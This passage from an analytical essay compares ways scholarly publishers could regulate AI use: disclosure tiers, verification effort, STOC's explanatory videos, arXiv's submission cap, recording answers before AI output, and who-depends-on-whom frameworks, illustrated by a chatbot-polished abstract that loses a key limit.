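A detector that judges wording could even rank papers in the wrong order. If the author rewrites the tolerance idea in her own words, the detector would find nothing, although a model supplied the argument. A colleague who takes no ideas from a model but has it rephrase every paragraph may get a high score. ICML's hidden phrases would not help with either paper, because they work only when someone gives a model a document the organisers have prepared.

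Rules about the *amount* of AI use have a related weakness. *ICLR 2026 Response to LLM-Generated Papers and Reviews*, from another machine-learning conference, announces that the organisers will reject papers with undisclosed extensive AI use. They reasonably point out that extensive or careless use often leads to false claims and invented references. But suppose that our author made 30 requests, of which 28 were about grammar, one was for rephrasing and one produced the new argument. Counting requests would classify 93% of her use as grammar correction and rank her use as less extensive than that of someone who made 60 requests about commas.

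A publisher could ask authors to declare the highest tier they reached, even briefly. This would work for an author who noticed the new argument and was willing to report it. A saved transcript would make the argument easier to notice, but someone would still have to read the transcript and decide whether the sentence about tolerance was a new idea or just a way to finish the paragraph.

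## What could rules track instead of tiers?

If neither the author nor the editor can reliably tell which tier a paper belongs in, publishers need either a good reason to keep tiers or something else to base rules on. Human-factors researchers have had much the same argument about levels of automation. In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* ran a special issue in which other specialists commented on a paper by David Kaber, an engineer who had helped develop such levels.

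### The case for keeping levels

According to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber acknowledged several criticisms of levels of automation, including that they don't identify who is responsible for what a system does. Jamieson and Skraaning report that he defended levels anyway because they are handy and because human-factors researchers have nothing better to offer designers.

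Levels of automation are most useful at the start of a project. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, places the original levels at the concept stage, when designers list feasible ways to divide the work and predict the results of each. Designers use other methods once they have detailed plans and prototypes. Endsley, whose five-level scale dates from 1995, also argued in 2018 that levels were useful but that designers needed a model covering more factors. In Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, the level is one of several choices, along with which function to automate and when.

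Levels also give people from different professions a common vocabulary. *Designing by Degree* adds descriptive names to an eight-level NASA scale so that designers, engineers, command staff and policy-makers can discuss the same system. Tiers could help publishers in both ways. An editor drafting a policy could start with a list of uses, from copyediting to whole studies, ask what might go wrong with each, and base the rules on the answers.

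Jamieson and Skraaning were not persuaded. They asked how handy a model can be if it predicts poorly, and they rejected the idea that researchers must keep a bad concept until they have a replacement. They also quoted a 1985 complaint that methods for dividing work between people and machines relied on large amounts of data on human performance that did not exist and probably never would. Tiers have the same problem, because to set the right rule for each one, a publisher would need to know how often authors miss errors in each kind of use, and nobody has measured that for most kinds of use.

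Miller's objection in *The Risks of Discretization* (2018) applies even to a good set of levels. As Kaber summarises it, dividing a complex problem into steps can reveal some links between automation and performance but loses details that designers need, such as how the person and the machine agree on who does what.

Suppose a journal requires disclosure when AI has changed more than 10% of the words in a paper. The journal then treats a paper with 11% changed the same as one with 90%, but differently from one with 9%. An author at 11% can also avoid the rule by undoing a few harmless edits. Asking for the exact percentage would fix both problems, but a finer scale helps only if it measures something that matters, and the percentage of words changed is a poor measure of risk. Deleting the word "not" can reverse a claim while changing far less than 1% of a paper.

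### Work that a machine can check

The effort needed to verify a result matters, and it can be low even if AI did almost everything. In December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question in mathematics. An operator is a rule for moving the points of a space, in this case a Hilbert space, which extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. The question was whether every operator of a certain kind must keep some smaller part of the space within itself, as a spinning globe keeps its axis in place. Claude's paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that keeps no such part within itself.

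An internal model found the argument, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, from the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), reports that a formal version also passed computer proof checkers. A proof checker tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It tests every step equally strictly, however many proofs have passed before, so it is not subject to complacency. It would reject a sign error like the one that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts in October.

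People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians meant. The mathematicians' problem is about spaces with infinitely many dimensions. If someone left out that condition, a space with one dimension would count as a counterexample, because its only smaller part is the single point zero, which the problem excludes. The proof would be trivial, and the checker would correctly accept it. An expert can read a statement and its definitions much faster than a whole proof, but the checker can't do that reading. It also can't detect whether the argument copies someone else's.

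Writing a proof in a form that a computer can check used to take a lot of work. Thomas Hales and his collaborators spent more than a decade on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls. AI has reduced that work, but most research has no equivalent of a proof checker.

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) gives an example from chemistry. The developers of A-Lab, an automated laboratory, first reported making 41 novel compounds out of 58 they attempted. Other researchers questioned what the products were and whether they were new, and a proof checker could not have settled either question. A later correction included a reanalysis of the measurements by hand, which confirmed 36 of the 40 syntheses still in the analysis and left four inconclusive. The correction also clarified that "novel" meant new to the laboratory's prediction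 platform, not necessarily to science.

Under a rule based on verification effort, authors might state, for each important AI output, how a reader could find an error in it and how long that would take. Authors could make checking easier by supplying source sentences with a summary, or the original data with a cleaning script. Reviewers could then focus on outputs that were hard to check and important to the result. Springer Nature already mentions verifiability in its green level, but applies the word to whole categories of use.

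The effort a check takes, however, depends on who does it. A statistician might take ten minutes to find a mistake in an analysis that a biologist would never find. A quick check may also test the wrong thing, as when a script passes all its software tests but still drops the oldest patients. And people may skip even a quick check, as they often do with references. A formal proof avoids this last problem because a journal can run the proof checker itself instead of trusting that the author did.

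### Explaining the work on video

A theorem can be correct even if none of its named authors understands it. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, decided that this was a problem in itself. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The organisers worried about the number and quality of submissions, and about talks by authors who could not answer basic questions.

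For its 2027 meeting, STOC therefore requires a video with every paper and treats a paper without one as withdrawn. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* asks for 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides or edit the recording, but a person has to present. The video can't correct an error in the paper or supply a missing proof. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject even a technically strong paper for a poor talk.

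This rule allows any amount of AI use and depends on what the author knows at the end. That knowledge is more closely related to *m*, the chance of missing an error, than the name of a task is. An author who can explain why each step of a proof is needed would probably have noticed a step that doesn't work. Preparing the talk may also teach her something she would otherwise have missed by leaving the proof to a model.

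Making a video takes authors a moderate amount of time, but watching the videos could take reviewers a lot. In *The STOC Video*, Huiberts (2026) describes spending half a week on a video for the 2026 meeting, but she enjoys making them and adds animations. STOC accepts a plain screen recording, which might take an afternoon. Watching 25 minutes of video once for each of the 1,665 papers on STOC's public list would take about 694 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 programme committee members. With three reviewers per paper, it would take each member 21 hours, which may be why watching is optional.

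A recording is also a weak examination because nobody can ask what happens if an assumption fails, and an author could rehearse a script that a model wrote. SocOpen's *AI policy*, for the social-science preprint server SocArXiv, raises a similar concern about rules in general, which is that models will probably learn from the published rules and produce submissions that follow only the letter of them. A short live conversation would be more difficult to prepare for, but it would also be harder to schedule than a recording.

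Even authors who understand their results can be wrong, since people have always been able to explain false proofs clearly. Allowing a paper to be rejected for its talk could also disadvantage authors who are nervous on camera or presenting in a foreign language. STOC describes its policies as experiments and won't announce its decisions until February 2027, so nobody can say yet whether the videos help reviewers find anything.

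### Limiting the number of papers

Rules can also limit *N*, the number of outputs, regardless of how people produce them. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the largest preprint server, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that people could once write papers only so fast, and volunteer moderators only had to deal with the few who went far beyond that practical limit. AI has made the limit uncertain. Submissions to arXiv rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions. Boboris calls the new rule a stopgap while arXiv works out better practices and improves its moderation.

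Submissions to arXiv still rose 4% from September to October, to about 42,000 papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is faster than the monthly rate of just under 3% at which submissions would double in two years. One month is too short to judge the policy, and submissions might have risen more without it, but there is no sign so far that the cap has reversed the growth.

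The cap will probably have a small effect. It affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers in a month, and 21,000 people submitting two each could produce October's total without exceeding it. It also applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to its other authors, so large collaborations can take turns submitting, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out.

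Conferences have had similar results with looser limits. STOC allows each author up to five papers. Its organisers had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable forecast for 2027. STOC's published list of submissions has 1,665. If each paper needs three reviews, a committee of 99 would have to arrange about 50 reviews per member, compared with 24 for 800 papers. ICLR limited authors to 20 papers each for 2027, or one if they had never published at a major conference in AI or a related field. STOC's organisers report that ICLR's submissions still tripled, from 20,000 to 60,000.

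A cap on submissions is easy to enforce, because a computer can count papers and nobody has to disclose their AI use. If it reduces the total, moderators and reviewers have more time for each paper and may miss fewer errors. Its weakness is that it treats every paper alike. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record each month now depends on how much time volunteers have, while researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can get from one question to the next in days. arXiv also counts rejected submissions towards the limit, so one rejection uses up half of a month's allowance.

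Under the two-paper cap, a researcher who checks everything and has three sound results must hold one back, while someone who has checked nothing may post two. The cap doesn't affect how many AI outputs a paper contains or how closely anyone checked them. It is a way to protect the people who check papers, but it doesn't determine which papers they should check most closely.

### Answering before the AI does

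Other rules could try to make people think while they use AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several such designs with 199 people, who had to choose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. In one design, people chose before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their choice. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in a third, they saw it only if they asked. The researchers compared these designs with ordinary ones that showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away.

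The designs that made people engage led them to accept fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions, though they still accepted some. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this over-reliance most. The benefit was larger on average for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a rule of this kind might most help authors who were already inclined to check.

Specialists reacted similarly in *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment by Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They found its advice less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording a reading first did not lengthen the task.

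Agreeing with an AI less often is an improvement only if people become better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. If a user who would have followed every answer instead rejects ten at random, she avoids one error on average and makes nine new ones. She makes fewer errors overall only if she rejects wrong answers at more than nine times the rate she rejects right ones. If the AI were right half the time, rejecting wrong answers at even a slightly higher rate than right ones would be enough.

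A publisher doesn't control the chatbots that authors use, so it would have to apply the idea indirectly. Preregistration is a precedent. Researchers who preregister a study publish their analysis plan before they see the data, which makes it harder to change the plan quietly afterwards. A journal could likewise ask authors to write down what they expect before an agent runs an analysis, and to explain any difference between that and the result. This would take a few minutes per analysis. The tutoring tool that gave hints instead of answers worked on a similar principle.

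However, a person who doesn't want to think can type anything into the box, and an editor would struggle to tell a real prediction from a careless one. Writing down an answer first also requires some idea of the answer, so a biologist who asks for a statistical model because she has never fitted one can't usefully commit to a result in advance.

### Describing who depends on whom

Some frameworks describe the whole arrangement between people and machines rather than a single quantity. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes a method in which designers start with a table of the steps in a task. For each step, they record who could do it alone, who could do it but not reliably, who could only help, and who could not do it at all. They then work out what each party must be able to see, predict and change about the other's work.

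A model could, for example, remove faulty readings from a dataset alone, but not reliably. A researcher could help because she knows that one clinic's scales were broken in March. The tool therefore has to show her the rows it has flagged before it removes them. A level of automation would describe who removes the readings, but not what the researcher knows or when the tool needs that information.

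Johnson's group used the method to build software that people used to control a robot in a 2013 competition run by the US military's research agency, and won the simulated round. The win shows that the method can work on a hard engineering problem, but not how much the method contributed, because no second team with the same people and equipment used levels instead. The method also requires data on what each party can do and a planned sequence of work, so Kaber, in his talk, assigns it to detailed design and later stages.

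Zheng and colleagues published the 9A framework for research in October 2026. Three of its nine concepts, which all begin with A, describe how people and AI divide a study: the activities it needs, the actors who carry them out, and the authority to make important decisions. In one system they analyse, AI agents generate and rank hypotheses, and a scientist chooses which ones to test. The framework distinguishes these roles because whoever controls the list of options can shape a decision without making it. Similarly, a critic agent may spot a problem but have no authority to stop the work.

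Zheng and colleagues also count human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for more checks and override the recommendation. Otherwise it risks becoming ceremonial. Approving a script without noticing which patients it drops would fail this standard.

Three more of the concepts concern how people and AI keep a study on course: what each participant needs to know, how they record and settle objections, and when they should change the division of work. The last three cover evaluation. For example, to test whether an AI critic improves research, Zheng and colleagues suggest comparing the same system with and without the critic, using the same model and similar total computing. Otherwise, any improvement might come from the extra computing the critic uses.

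Nobody has yet tested the framework in this way. Zheng and colleagues call it conceptual, say that its proposed relationships are untested in real scientific settings, and warn that keeping the records it requires takes time and money. They think simpler arrangements may suit small, low-risk tasks that are easy to check. Rules based on the framework would be demanding, since an author would have to describe each decision and the evidence available to whoever made it. Logs of the work could supply some of this information, but someone would have to read them.

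### One polished abstract

These rules would apply differently to the same small task. Suppose 60 office workers finish a course of exercises for back pain and another 40 drop out, some because the exercises hurt. The researcher ends her abstract with "The exercises reduced back pain in the 60 office workers who finished the course." She asks a chatbot to polish the sentence, and it returns "The exercises reduce back pain in office workers."

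This is at the bottom of most tiers. STOC, for instance, does not require authors to disclose minor copy-editing or improvements to the clarity of their own text. SocOpen notes that people may use AI to copy-edit or translate and that it may alter the text in the process, with or without human oversight, so the label "copy-editing" doesn't tell an editor whether anyone looked. The other rules would ask for different things:

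| Basis of the rule | What it asks for | Who might notice the lost limit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier of use | Nothing, or a line about language help | The author, if she happens to look | Under a minute |
| Verification cost | The draft beside the polished version | The author or an editor | 5 minutes |
| Shown understanding | A video about the study | A reviewer who compares it with the abstract | 25 minutes to watch, and more to make |
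| Volume | No more than two papers a month | Nobody in particular | None for most authors |
| Engagement | The main claim and its limits, in writing, before polishing | The author, if she compares the two | 2 minutes |
| Who depends on whom | A record of who approved the changes and what they saw | The author, if she realises that she never saw them | 10 minutes |

If three polished abstracts in 100 lose an important limit, comparing every draft at five minutes each takes just under three hours for each changed claim. Watching a video for every paper takes nearly 14 hours per changed claim. These figures rest on guessed times, except for the length of the video. The video tests much more than the abstract, but it would be a very slow way to protect one sentence. It might also fail, because an author who builds her slides from the polished abstract could repeat the broader claim in the video.

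No software can check these edits the way the proof checker checks a proof. Software can mark every changed word, including "reduced" and "who finished the course", but only someone who knows about the 40 dropouts can see that the second change matters more than the first.

Of these safeguards, writing the claim down first is the quickest one that could catch the change. She could have written "reduced pain among those who finished, but 40 dropped out" in a few seconds and then compared the new sentence with it. An editor could ask to see the note, but could not tell whether she wrote it before or after she used the chatbot.
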